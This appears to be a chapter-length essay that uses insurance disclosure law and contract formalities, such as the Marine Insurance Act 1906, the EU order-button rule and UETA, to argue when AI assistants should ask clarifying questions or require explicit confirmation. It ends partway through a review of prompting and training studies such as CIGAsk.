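Parliament wrote the applicant's duty into the Marine Insurance Act 1906, and courts applied the same principles to every kind of insurance. Section 18, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book's *Disclosure by assured*, required applicants to disclose every material circumstance they knew. A circumstance was material if it "would influence the judgment of a prudent insurer" in setting the premium or deciding whether to take the risk. Applicants did not have to disclose facts that reduced the risk, facts that were common knowledge, or facts whose disclosure the insurer had waived.

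If an applicant left out a material fact, the insurer could avoid the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. The insurer could then refuse every claim and recover anything it had already paid, although it usually had to return the premium. If the fact was material, a court could not refuse avoidance, as Brooke explains in *Materiality in Insurance Contracts*. In 1994 the House of Lords added a requirement that the insurer show it would have refused the policy or changed its terms if it had known the fact.

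This is about as strong as a penalty default gets, since someone who left out one fact could lose all their cover. But it still didn't get consumers to speak. In 2009 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that propose changes to the law, reported in *Consumer Insurance Law* that most consumers didn't know they had to volunteer anything. Those who did know might have no idea what was relevant to an insurer.

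For example, a Mrs Lambert insured her family's jewellery with the Co-operative Insurance Society. The insurer didn't ask about her husband's criminal record, and she didn't mention his recent conviction. When she claimed £311 for lost jewellery, the insurer treated the policy as void, and in 1975 the Court of Appeal upheld its right to do so. One judge, Mr Justice Mackenna, thought she probably saw no need to mention the conviction, because "She is not an underwriter". He added that the insurer would be acting decently if it paid her anyway.

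Mrs Lambert knew the fact but didn't realize it mattered. A penalty can overcome people's reluctance or laziness, but it doesn't help them identify which of the thousands of things they know would interest an underwriter. The mill owner in *Hadley v. Baxendale* could more easily tell what to disclose, because it's obvious that a carrier might want to know that a late delivery will keep a mill idle.

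The financial regulator tried to solve the problem with a guide that told consumers to "disclose everything, however irrelevant it may seem at the time". The Law Commissions answered that people can't write out their life histories for an insurer, and that insurers wouldn't have the staff to read them. The staffing objection is weaker for an AI, which can read a life history in seconds, but the objection about writing applies just as much to a manager giving an AI instructions. Giving the assistant access to the office's records would spare the manager that writing, but the agents tested on TiGanEval often had the evidence they needed and mishandled it.

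### Making the insurer ask

By 2009, industry practice had moved ahead of the law. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes at no charge to consumers, no longer let insurers rely on a consumer's failure to mention something the insurer hadn't asked about. But its binding awards were capped at £100,000, and the courts still had to apply the 1906 rules.

Some insurers also still relied on the duty to volunteer information. The Law Commissions read 47 recent ombudsman decisions and found five in which the insurer had avoided a policy over information it had never requested. In one, a couple claimed for water damage and the insurer objected that the husband hadn't reported a conviction for common assault the month before. It argued that the policy was "a monthly contract", so the couple had to report anything relevant every month. Separately, a motor insurer told a charity for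 reformed offenders that customers had to volunteer their unspent convictions, even though it had written to the Law Commissions in favour of abolishing the duty.

Parliament enacted the Law Commissions' proposals as the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, which took effect in April 2013. A consumer must now take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts, which in practice means answering the insurer's questions honestly and carefully. The Law Commissions reasoned that the facts relevant to consumer insurance are well known and predictable, so insurers can ask about them.

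A clear question also justifies a heavier penalty for a wrong answer, because the consumer can tell from it that the fact matters. The Act therefore presumes that a consumer knew a matter was relevant if the insurer asked a clear and specific question about it. Someone who is asked about heart attacks and leaves one out has to explain why, perhaps by showing that their doctor never told them about it.

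Insurers can still ask general questions, but they bear more of the risk of a misunderstanding. If a form asks whether there are "any other hazards", the Law Commissions would expect someone who makes fireworks at home to say so. They wouldn't necessarily expect someone who lives near a river to mention it, because an insurer that wants to assess flood risk should ask about it.

How carefully a consumer has to answer depends partly on how the insurer asks. In one case, a woman applying by phone was asked about an old claim for a burst pipe. She hesitated over the amount and guessed £7,000 or £8,000. It had been £12,800, and the insurer later treated her policy as void. The Law Commissions thought the standard of care should reflect the insurer's failure to ask her to check her records. Likewise, if a manager tells an AI assistant "about twenty, I think", the assistant should ask the manager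 to check before it buys paper the office can't return.

### Matching the penalty to the mistake

The duty to volunteer was also too harsh on people who should have spoken up. The Law Commissions describe a woman who carelessly failed to disclose hearing loss when she bought critical illness cover, which pays out on diagnosis of certain serious diseases. She later developed leukaemia. If the insurer had known about her hearing loss, it would have excluded hearing problems from the policy and paid the leukaemia claim in full. It tried to treat the whole policy as void, as the law allowed, but the ombudsman ordered it to pay.

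The 2012 Act replaced this all-or-nothing penalty with graded remedies.

| How the consumer answered | What the insurer would have done with a correct answer | What the insurer can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly and with reasonable care | Makes no difference | Nothing, so it pays in full |
| Carelessly | Charged a higher premium | Reduce the claim in proportion |
| Carelessly | Added an exclusion or another term | Apply that term to the claim |
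| Carelessly | Refused to sell the policy | Avoid the policy and return the premium |
| Deliberately or recklessly | Refused, or changed the price or terms | Avoid the policy and keep the premium, unless keeping it would be unfair |

A consumer's wrong answer counts as deliberate or reckless only if they knew or didn't care that it was untrue or misleading, and knew or didn't care that the matter was relevant. One woman in the ombudsman's files had an eating disorder that made it hard for her to recognise her condition as psychiatric, and she didn't mention it when asked about psychiatric illness. She later developed multiple sclerosis. If she had answered correctly, the insurer would have excluded mental illness and charged 50% more, so she received two-thirds of her claim. The Law Commissions agreed that she had been unreasonable but not dishonest.

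Reducing a claim in proportion gives the consumer the cover that their premium would have bought at the right price. Suppose £100,000 of cover should have cost £2,000, but the consumer paid £1,000 because of a careless answer. The insurer pays £50,000, so the consumer gains nothing from the mistake. This remedy wouldn't deter a liar, though. Someone who lied to get the lower price would receive £50,000 if the insurer found out, which is fair value for £1,000, and £100,000 if it didn't. Lying might make them a lot of money and would never lose them any, so the law needs a harsher penalty for it.

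The rules for an assistant could make a similar distinction. If a manager carelessly gives the wrong floor for a delivery, the office should pay for a second trip, and the assistant shouldn't cancel the whole order. But if a manager falsely says a backup exists, just to get past a check, the assistant should stop accepting that manager's word about backups.

### Businesses still have to volunteer

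The Insurance Act 2015 removed section 18 of the *Marine Insurance Act 1906* from August 2016. Section 17 still contains the principle of "utmost good faith", but no longer the right to avoid the policy. For businesses, the 2015 Act replaced section 18 with a duty of fair presentation. A business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. Failing that, according to the study guide PastPaperHero in *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, it must provide enough information to alert a prudent insurer, which must then make further enquiries.

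The business must also present the information in a reasonably clear and accessible way, so it can't just hand the insurer thousands of unsorted documents. If it fails to meet these duties, the insurer's remedies are graded much as they are in consumer insurance.

A factory that makes specialist chemicals may face dangers that no standard form mentions, and it probably has a broker who knows what underwriters look for. It therefore knows both the facts and why they matter. But the owner of a café with three staff may know no more about underwriting than Mrs Lambert did. The Law Commissions asked whether firms with fewer than ten staff should have the same protection as consumers, and most respondents favoured more protection for these firms.

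Under section 19 of Germany's Insurance Contract Act, in force since 2008, applicants have to disclose only what the insurer has asked about in writing. The rule generally covers businesses as well as consumers. The insurer must also warn applicants separately about the consequences of a wrong answer.

Australia's Insurance Contracts Act 1984 set a compromise, requiring applicants to disclose what they knew, or what a reasonable person would have known, to be relevant to the insurer. That would probably have protected Mrs Lambert. Since October 2021, Australian consumers have only had to take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts, while businesses still have to disclose. New Zealand's Contracts of Insurance Act 2024 follows Britain in requiring reasonable care from consumers and fair presentation from businesses. Its main duties start by November 2027.

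### What happened to claims

Around 2007, British insurers refused about 12% of critical illness claims because of non-disclosure. COVER's *ABI reinforces disclosure importance; dispells 'act of God' myth* gives a later figure of about 2%, down from a peak of nearly 20%. It isn't clear whether the 2% is a share of all claims or of refusals.

The 2012 Act does not account for all of the improvement. Complaints to the ombudsman about non-disclosure in critical illness insurance fell from 308 in 2006–07 to 105 in 2008–09, well before the Act. In January 2008 the Association of British Insurers (ABI) had issued guidance against "underwriting at claims", the practice of searching a customer's medical records for discrepancies only after the customer made a claim, which was much the same abuse that Mansfield had warned about. The guidance also told insurers to grade their remedies, so it is hard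 to separate the effect of asking from the effect of milder penalties.

More recent figures don't isolate the effect of the Act either. Insurers paid 97.9% of individual protection claims in 2025, according to the ABI's *Protection insurers pay out £7.84 billion to help customers safeguard their finances*, and the share has been at least that high for over a decade. Health & Protection reports that a group of mutual insurers paid 92.6% of new claims in 2025, and that non-disclosure accounted for 49% of those they declined. At most about 3.6% of new claims were therefore declined for non-disclosure, but this suggests that asking hasn't eliminated it.

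The reform seems to have been cheap. Consultants working for the ABI estimated in 2007 that the proposals would increase payments across life and protection insurance by up to £22 million a year. By 2009 the Law Commissions thought at least 80% of this increase had already happened through changes in practice. They expected the Act itself to add about £4.4 million, or roughly 0.08%, to premiums.

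The old approach also hurt insurers. Sales of stand-alone critical illness policies fell by 49% in one year while newspapers were reporting on refused claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re named bad publicity about claims as one of several causes. An assistant that keeps punishing people for leaving out details they couldn't have known to include may likewise lose its users before they learn to give better instructions.

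### Who should ask in an office

Suppose an assistant is about to install an update that will disable a building's electronic doors for two hours on Sunday. The manager knows that a team will be working that day but not that the update affects the doors, and so, like Mrs Lambert, doesn't realise that the team's plans matter. A rule that penalised the manager for not mentioning the team would not help, but the assistant could solve the problem by asking, "Will anyone be in the building on Sunday?"

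The division of work in consumer insurance fits this case well, with the party that knows which facts matter asking and the party that knows the facts answering with care. Asking "Is there anything else I should know?" wouldn't be enough, because the manager could honestly say no. The assistant should also explain why it is asking, because if it says that the doors won't open, the manager may remember the security guard as well.

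A rule of "no number, no order" still suits the order for paper, because the manager already knows that an order needs a number.

Some principals are more like a business buying insurance. An engineer who tells an agent to move a database may know that one old table feeds the payroll, and that this kind of dependency can cause problems in a move. The agent may have no reason to suspect it. It is fair to expect the engineer to mention the table. The duty of fair presentation suggests that the engineer should briefly describe what is unusual, clearly enough for the agent to see where it needs to ask more. Handing over the whole project archive would be like burying the insurer in documents.

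But expertise doesn't carry over from one subject to another. When the same engineer wants the agent to arrange travel insurance, the engineer is an ordinary consumer, and the agent should go back to asking questions. It also shouldn't assume someone is an expert just because they use technical words.

### When there are too many questions

Replacing a duty to volunteer information with a duty to answer questions helps only if people can answer them. In 15 of the 47 ombudsman cases, the Law Commissions thought at least one question could be considered unclear. Some questions listed a dozen conditions in one sentence, mixing serious diseases with minor problems. One asked about every doctor, clinic or osteopath consulted in the past seven years. Another asked whether a property had ever had subsidence, which the owner of a house more than a century old may have no way of knowing. A third asked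 about any disorder that had required "regular treatment", without saying what counted as regular.

People answer such questions by leaving out whatever seems trivial, so they again have to guess what the insurer cares about. In *Zeller v. British Caymanian Insurance* (2008), a case from the Cayman Islands, an applicant hadn't mentioned a doctor's visit at which he had a slightly raised cholesterol reading. The Privy Council found that he had acted in good faith, because an applicant asked about visits to the doctor is expected to use his judgement about which ones are worth mentioning.

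A specific question can also fail. Insurers asked about numbness or tingling because these can be early signs of multiple sclerosis, but nearly everyone has had pins and needles. One woman answered no because she had been told that the tingling in her legs came from recently giving birth. She was later diagnosed with the disease.

When the penalty for a wrong answer is strict, each extra question gives applicants another chance to lose their cover by mistake. Insurers used to add a clause that made an applicant's answers the "basis of the contract", which allowed them to refuse a claim over any error. In *Dawsons Ltd v. Bonnin* (1922), a furniture firm mistakenly wrote that it kept its lorry at its address in central Glasgow. The lorry was usually parked on the outskirts, where the risk was probably lower, but the House of Lords still let the insurer refuse to pay. The 2012 Act abolished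 these clauses for consumers.

A form with forty questions would work no better than a list of forty assumptions. The manager would skim it, and the supplier could point to question 31 when something went wrong. Insurers have some excuse for long forms, because they traditionally had to ask everything at once. But an assistant can first ask whether anyone will be in the building on Sunday and, only if the answer is yes, ask which doors they need.

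## Requiring explicit confirmation before serious acts

Suppose the assistant asks whether anyone will be in the building on Sunday, and the manager replies, "Should be fine." That could be permission to install the update, or it could just mean that the manager isn't expecting anyone. If the assistant takes it as permission and is wrong, the weekend team won't be able to open the doors. Contract law has long dealt with this kind of ambiguity by requiring a particular form, such as a signed document or a seal, before courts will enforce some serious promises.

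### What a legal form is for

The American legal scholar Lon Fuller wrote in *Consideration and Form*, a 1941 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, that these forms serve three functions: evidence, caution and channeling.

A form helps prove that a contract exists and what it says, in case the parties later disagree. Written documents, witnesses and notaries all do this. The Romans had a spoken form, the *stipulatio*, in which the parties had to spell out their promise aloud. The ceremony helped them, and perhaps any bystanders, remember the terms.

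A formal requirement also makes people hesitate. Someone who has to visit a notary before giving away a house has time to reconsider. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of an online casebook, lists deterrence as a separate fourth function, but it's hard to tell apart from caution.

Channeling means that people who want to be legally bound have a recognised way to show it. Fuller compared this to language, which works only if speakers use words their listeners know. A court might have to guess whether "You can have my car when I retire" is a promise or a pleasantry, but it doesn't have to guess what a signed and sealed deed means.

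A confirmation button can do all of this for an AI assistant. If the manager has to press "Disable doors, Sunday 2–4 p.m.", the click leaves a record, the wording gives the manager a reason to pause, and the assistant doesn't have to interpret "should be fine".

These functions can conflict, since caution favours a form that takes some effort and channeling favours one that people can use easily whenever they mean it. Kennedy (2024), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, credits Fuller with coming closer to modern policy analysis than any earlier writer, but thinks Fuller underplayed the conflict among the factors he identified.

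### No form, no effect

A formal requirement works as a default rule. Traditionally, a written promise had no legal effect by default if the person making it got nothing in return, but that person could make it binding by adding a seal.

The U.C.C.'s rule on missing quantities has the same structure, and it also applies to email. If a buyer emails an offer for "widgets" and the seller accepts by email, the messages count as signed writings, but a court still won't enforce the deal because neither message states a quantity.

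Craswell also treats formalities as default rules but notes that, unlike other penalty defaults, they needn't be slanted against either side. The law could fill in a missing quantity with 50 boxes, or with the number most buyers want, as long as it fixed the number in advance. A default of zero is convenient because nobody can breach a promise to deliver nothing, so a court never has to measure damages. Doing nothing by default has a similar advantage for an assistant, because an update it hasn't installed leaves nothing to undo.

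A default of no effect also needs an altering rule, which specifies what a party must do to escape the default. Craswell points out that a badly chosen altering rule can defeat the default's purpose. If a seller can escape a default by adding a clause to a 30-page contract that nobody reads, the buyer learns nothing. But if the seller has to point out and explain every such clause, the buyer may not want to sit through the explanations, and both sides may keep a default that suits neither. Two modern laws on online orders deal with this problem differently.

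### A chance to correct the mistake

According to Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, 49 American states have enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law. Suppose a shopper on a stationer's website means to order 10 boxes of paper but types 100. Under section 10(2), the shopper can escape the order if the website gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.

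*Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, the Massachusetts Legislature's version of the rule, lists the conditions on this right. The shopper must promptly tell the stationer after learning of the mistake, take reasonable steps to return the paper, and not have used or benefited from it. The stationer can't remove this right in its terms.

The drafters wanted to give sellers a reason to build in a check. A website can show the shopper everything they have entered, or send a confirmation that the shopper has to accept. If it does either, the shopper loses this special right, and the ordinary law of mistake applies. The drafters thought this protection mattered more when a person deals with a program, because two people are more likely to catch an error before either acts on it.

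Section 10 also covers parties who have agreed on a procedure for catching errors. Suppose an office and a stationer agree that both will check a confirmation code on every order. The office's software changes an order for 100 boxes to 1,000, and the stationer ships them without checking the code. If the check would have revealed the error and the office did its part, the office can avoid being bound by the order. The loss falls on the party that skipped the check, even though the office's software made the error.

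Stern and Greenwood apply section 10(2) to AI shopping agents. They argue that a customer whose agent buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one could reverse the purchase if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error. The text of the section gives this reading little support. The section covers an error "made by the individual", and the drafters explained that the ordinary law of mistake, or an agreed security procedure, deals with errors that the software makes. The section also refers to the electronic agent "of another person", which describes the stationer's website better than an assistant working for the shopper.

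Stern and Greenwood accept that the law here is "largely untested". They ask whether any purchase by an agent should count as final before the customer has had a chance to review it, and how long the customer should get. They recommend that agents let customers review and correct a purchase before it goes through, and this advice doesn't depend on their reading of the statute.

South Africa has a similar rule for people who make typing errors when dealing with electronic agents. But Pistorius (2008) notes that an error's effect there depends on whether the deal counts as a consumer or an automated transaction, and most deals are both.

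### The words on the button

The European Union's 2011 directive on consumer rights regulates the wording of the confirmation. A button that places an order must carry only the words "order with obligation to pay" or an equally unambiguous phrase. Otherwise, the order doesn't bind the consumer.

In *Fuhrmann-2* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how strictly to apply this requirement. A consumer had used Booking.com to reserve four double rooms at a German hotel. He looked at the rooms and prices, entered his companions' names, and clicked "complete booking". He never turned up, and the hotel billed him €2,240 in cancellation fees.

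The consumer had seen the prices and may well have known that he would have to pay. Another German court had been willing to look at the whole ordering process to decide whether a label was clear enough. The Court of Justice ruled that only the words on the button count, because consumers shouldn't have to infer from the surrounding pages that they are committing themselves to pay, and rewording a button is not a great burden for a business. The Court left the local court to decide whether "complete booking" was clear enough in German. The local court had already suggested that it wasn't, because people also use "booking" for reservations that cost nothing.

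This strict approach can excuse a customer who understood perfectly well, but anyone can read a few words and tell whether the seller has complied, and no court has to work out what somebody understood years earlier. An AI has a similar choice when it needs approval for a serious act. It could infer approval from the whole conversation, and would often be right. But when it was wrong, the principal would have done nothing they could recognise as giving permission.

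A later case shows how an outsider can exploit the penalty. A German tenant hired a company called Conny online to recover excess rent, ticking a box to accept terms that gave Conny a third of the annual rent saved if it succeeded. The landlords objected that Conny had no proper authority to act for the tenant, because its order button didn't mention payment. In *Online orders* (2024), a press release on the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the rule applies even when payment depends on a later event. The consumer isn't bound by an order placed with a button that doesn't mention payment, but can confirm it.

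Without that last point, a rule meant to protect consumers would have helped the landlords against their tenant. An assistant should allow for the same kind of correction. If it finds it has sent a contract without the required approval, it should tell the manager, who can then adopt the contract or try to withdraw it.

ECC Netherlands' *Court of Justice* reports that Conny has since changed the wording on its button. One company's response is only slight evidence that the penalty works, but it is the response the rule was designed to produce. The wording can be simple. For example, CMS's *AI shopping agents* gives "Buy now" as an acceptable label under the British version of the rule. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the EU is also extending the approach to withdrawing from a contract, which consumers will be able to do with a button.

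### When an agent presses the button

A clear label on an order button doesn't inform a buyer who never sees it. In November 2024 the search engine Perplexity gave paying subscribers a "Buy with Pro" button, which orders a product using their saved address and billing details. The user still has to press that button, but agents such as OpenAI's Operator can work through a shop's website for the user, who may never see the label on the shop's order button.

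In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine telling an agent to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora. Within an hour the trip is booked and paid for, and the user loves it. They also cite a *Washington Post* column about an OpenAI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. They propose that agents explain themselves both before and after acting, so that users can prevent mistakes as well as correct them.

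An agent should explain an order to the user before placing it, because the shop may be entitled to treat the order as the user's own. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, if someone programs a computer to restock inventory, the computer's purchase orders count as that person's. The user therefore has to confirm before the agent reaches the shop's order button.

Article 26 of the draft Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would apply to businesses that offer consumers software that can make contracts on their behalf. On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none (William Fry, *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, 2026).

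Before asking for confirmation, the agent would have to show basic information such as the price and the seller's identity. According to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the business would also have to confirm the consumer's choice of setting on a durable medium, meaning something the consumer can keep. The proposal still has to pass through the EU's legislature, and Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) says there is no timeline yet.

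If the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's approval, even if the consumer had turned confirmations off. This rule works somewhat like a penalty default for the provider, because a provider that wants its agent to buy without stopping for approval has a reason to turn down commissions.

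The law firm Bristows, which CIOtrends cites, says a commission that the seller pays only after a completed sale may not count as payment "for proposing" the contract. If it doesn't, providers could avoid the rule by changing when they get paid. It is also unclear whether a retailer's own shopping agent has a conflict of interest under the proposal.

An agent's spending authority, or mandate, needs a record in case the user and the provider later disagree about a purchase. The record should show what the user saw and approved for that specific purchase, including the item, price, seller and time. If a manager approves 20 boxes at $40 and the price rises to $60 before the order goes through, the agent should ask again.

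The user should be able to keep a copy too. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a sender who stops a recipient from storing or printing an electronic record can't enforce that record against the recipient. A provider likewise shouldn't be able to rely on an approval that only the provider can look up.

### Why people stop reading

A confirmation request can prevent a mistake only if somebody reads it. People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. A manager who has approved forty harmless requests may well approve the forty-first without reading it.

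Suppose an assistant carries out ten serious acts a week. Each has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a wrong act does 1,000 arbitrary units of harm, so the expected harm is 500 units a week. If the manager reads 90% of the confirmation screens and catches every mistake on those, the screens prevent 450 of those units.

Now suppose the assistant also confirms 90 minor acts a week, each with the same chance of error but a harm of only 10. These acts add 45 to the expected harm, for a total of 545. If the extra screens lead the manager to read only half of all the screens, confirmations prevent about 273 of the 545. Confirming all 100 acts prevents less harm than confirming the original ten whenever the manager reads fewer than about 83% of the screens, even if clicking takes no effort.

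The numbers are invented, and how quickly attention fades will vary between people and tasks. But they illustrate how each unnecessary confirmation makes the necessary ones less effective. Comparing only the harm a question prevents with the time it takes to answer misses this effect.

An assistant's provider may still prefer to show too many confirmation screens. Section 10(2) depends on whether the program offered a chance to correct an error, even if nobody noticed that chance. Stern and Greenwood tell providers that a customer who could have corrected a purchase and didn't has arguably adopted it. A screen that everyone ignores could therefore protect the provider without helping the customer.

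The EU rule is better in this respect, because a vague label gives the seller no protection. The Conny tenant had accepted terms that stated the fee, but the button still had to mention payment. Even so, no label can make people read it. If an office's records show that managers approve nearly everything within a second, and approve wrong orders as readily as right ones, the confirmations aren't preventing mistakes.

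### Which acts need a form, and what it should show

An assistant should require formal confirmation when a mistake would do serious harm that people couldn't easily reverse by the time they noticed it. The principal must also be able to recognise the mistake from a short description. A manager can't usefully approve 400 lines of database commands, but might well object to "This will delete the table that payroll uses." If nobody can describe the act in terms the manager understands, somebody else should approve it.

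The examples below apply this rule to an office.

| Proposed act | Formal confirmation? | Wording on the button |
|---|---|---|
| Order the usual 20 boxes of returnable paper | No | None needed |
| Order 35 boxes that the office can't return | Yes | "Pay $1,400, no returns" |
| Send a routine message to one colleague | No | None needed |
| Announce a price change to 3,000 customers | Yes | "Send to 3,000 customers now" |
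| Move exact copies of files to a recycle bin | No | None needed |
| Permanently delete 250 old documents | Yes | "Delete 250 documents for good" |

Two of these acts are purchases, two are messages and two remove files, but only one of each pair needs a form, so the category alone can't determine when to require one. Requiring approval for every purchase would be easier to administer, but it would interrupt the manager even for the usual 20 boxes. A spending limit is a reasonable compromise for purchases if the assistant also asks about unusual ones below the limit.

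"Continue" would be a poor label for any of these buttons, for the same reason that "complete booking" was doubtful. Just above the button, the form should show anything unusual about the act, such as "You normally order 20 boxes" or "12 of these documents are signed contracts", and any assumption the manager might want to correct. The delivery address can go further down if it is the usual one.

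The manager should be able to change 35 to 20 on the form itself. If the only choices are "yes" and "no", the manager can stop a wrong order but has to start again to get the right one, which makes it tempting to accept an order that is nearly right.

For the most dangerous acts, the assistant could borrow from the *stipulatio* and have the principal supply the important term. A manager who has to enter the number of boxes has to think about it, whereas people can press a button without reading it. This works only if the form doesn't already display the answer, since people could then copy it without thinking. Entering a term takes longer than clicking, so the assistant should rarely require it.

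The assistant shouldn't accept anything in place of the form. "Looks good" in a conversation about a draft isn't permission to send it to 3,000 customers. An email in the manager's inbox saying "approved" isn't permission either, because someone else could have written it.

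## Getting a language model to ask the right questions

An assistant that should ask whether anyone will be in the building on Sunday has to notice that it needs to ask, then choose a question whose answer tells it what to do. Developers can encourage this by writing rules for the model, putting instructions in the text it reads before each conversation, or rewarding good questions during training.

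### Written rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". The February 2025 version included the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This rule was a guideline, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* ranks guidelines last in its September 2025 order of authority, below instructions from developers and users. The rule is therefore itself a default rule, since a user can tell the model to stop asking questions.

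The October 2025 version has an example much like the shared folder, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, OpenAI (2025) wants the assistant to identify which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about the user's intent, and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" leaves the model to judge when a question is worth asking.

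A principle that OpenAI added in September 2025 comes closer to a penalty default. It compares an agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work. The user must agree, explicitly or implicitly, to what the agent may do, which intermediate goals it may pursue and what it may spend. Read strictly, this means an agent with no agreement on costs couldn't buy anything, so users who knew the rule would have a reason to state a budget. But implicit agreement is enough, so a user who says nothing about money may get the purchase anyway. Under another principle, agents should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. This is a sensible fallback, but it gives people little reason to specify what they want.

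None of these rules is a penalty default, because they cover how the model should handle an unclear instruction and aren't designed to get the user to write a clearer one. The release notes for the August 2026 update list no change to these rules, though the notes also mention small changes that aren't itemised. The Spec describes intended behaviour, so OpenAI still has to get its models to follow it.

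### Prompts

A developer can also write a system prompt, which the model reads before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), for example, opens by telling the model which version of Claude it is. A company building an office assistant could add a line telling it to ask about missing quantities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* says that GPT-5.2's handling of ambiguity "improves with clarification prompts".

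It isn't clear how much prompts can help. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tested several on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 1,952 queries about financial tables and text. When the prompt let the model choose whether to ask or answer, it asked about a larger share of the clear queries (41%) than of the ambiguous ones (33%). The researchers conclude that prompted models either ask about every query or ask vague questions. The evidence that they ask about every query is weak, because the prompt that produced this result told the model to always ask first.

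Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, improves a prompt by having the agent separately rate how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and how confident it is in its next action. If the rating for the request is 0.5 or higher, the agent has to ask. A single confidence rating wouldn't show whether the agent needs to ask. An agent told to "find me a shirt" might report low confidence because many shirts are similar, in which case it should proceed carefully, or because it doesn't know the user's size, in which case it should ask.

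Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping tasks and simulated household chores, half of them deliberately underspecified. The F1 score combines the share of underspecified tasks that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were needed. F1 averaged about 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for chores. Across both, it was about 0.28 higher than when the same models reported a single confidence score. But the models varied widely, with GLM-4.7 asking questions on 83% of the underspecified shopping tasks and GPT-5.1 on 11%.

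Better questions also didn't lead to more finished work. Across these tasks and three standard benchmarks with nothing deliberately removed, the average success rate was 28.6% with the single score and 27.0% with the two ratings. The difference is small enough to be chance, but Matsnev attributes it to agents spending much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action itself.

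### Why models trained to answer rarely ask

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that language models learn mainly to answer questions, and their training gives them little guidance on when to ask one. Human ratings can make this worse. When a rater compares a confident answer to an ambiguous request with a clarifying question, the answer looks more complete, and the rater may not notice that it assumed one reading of the request. Deng and colleagues add that the usual ratings reward fluent wording more than useful information, so models that do ask tend to ask safe, general questions.

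Researchers had been trying for some years to train language models to ask better questions. Li and colleagues describe STaR-GATE, a 2024 method that trained a model on its own conversations, keeping only those that ended well. The method could not isolate which question in a conversation had helped. In 2025, Zhang, Knox and Choi simulated the later turns of a conversation before deciding which reply was better, so that a question could get credit for the answer it led to. The simulated turns gave only a yes-or-no signal.

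Showing a model good examples isn't enough to make it ask questions. Li and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,300 conversations that contained clarifying questions. Its answers became more accurate, but it asked no questions in the test. When they then rewarded it only for correct answers, it asked questions on about 9% of the ambiguous queries. Reinforcement learning can only make a behaviour more frequent if the model already tries it, and a model that hardly ever asks questions produces few to reward.

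### CIGAsk's two rewards

Li and colleagues' training method, CIGAsk, gives separate rewards for the decision to ask and the quality of the question. The model receives a query and can think, ask or answer. If it asks, GPT-4o plays the user. GPT-4o is given the user's intended meaning but told not to reveal the answer, and it pushes back on vague questions. The model makes five attempts at each query, with up to three questions in each. The training algorithm then raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the average of the five.

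The reward for a question is its counterfactual information gain, or IG:

IG = log P(correct answer | conversation with the user's reply) − log P(correct answer | the same conversation without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model supplies both probabilities. The logarithm is natural, and IG can't go below −0.5 or above 2. IG has a weight of 0.3, so it adds between −0.15 and 0.60 to the score for each question.

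The asymmetric ambiguity bonus rewards the model for deciding correctly whether to ask. It depends on a label in the training data that marks the query as ambiguous or unambiguous.

| Query | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Clear | −0.30 | 0 |

The model also gets between 0 and 1 for its final answer, depending on how closely the words match the correct one. The total is therefore:

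Reward = answer score + 0.3 × IG for each question + ambiguity bonus

The algorithm compares attempts at the same query, so only the difference in reward between asking and not asking matters. Asking scores 0.60 higher than not asking on an ambiguous query and 0.30 lower on a clear one. If these were the only rewards and the algorithm didn't rescale them, asking would raise the expected reward whenever the chance that the query was ambiguous exceeded one in three. That threshold is the same for every query, but a developer who used this reward to train an office assistant would have to vary it, because a needless question about an irreversible deletion is much more tolerable than one about 20 boxes of returnable paper.

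### A worked example

In one test query, a user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" The table gives figures for 2018 and 2019, and the user means 2019, so the answer is 73,260. The probabilities below are invented, but the two questions come from the researchers' comparison.

Suppose the frozen model assigns the correct answer a 40% probability. CIGAsk asks which period the user means, the user replies "as of December 31, 2019", and the probability rises to 80%. The information gain is log(0.8 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.69, and the reward for the question is 0.3 × 0.69, or about 0.21. If a prompted model instead asks, "Could you provide more context?", the user only repeats the query, so the probability stays at 40% and the reward is zero.

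| What the model does | Answer score | Question reward | Ambiguity bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which period, then answers correctly | 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.51 |
| Asks for more context, then answers wrongly | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Guesses correctly without asking | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| Guesses wrongly without asking | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

A good question scores the most, and a lucky guess still scores more than a useless question. These totals are only a guide, because the algorithm rescales the question rewards separately from the other rewards before combining them.

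### What CIGAsk achieved

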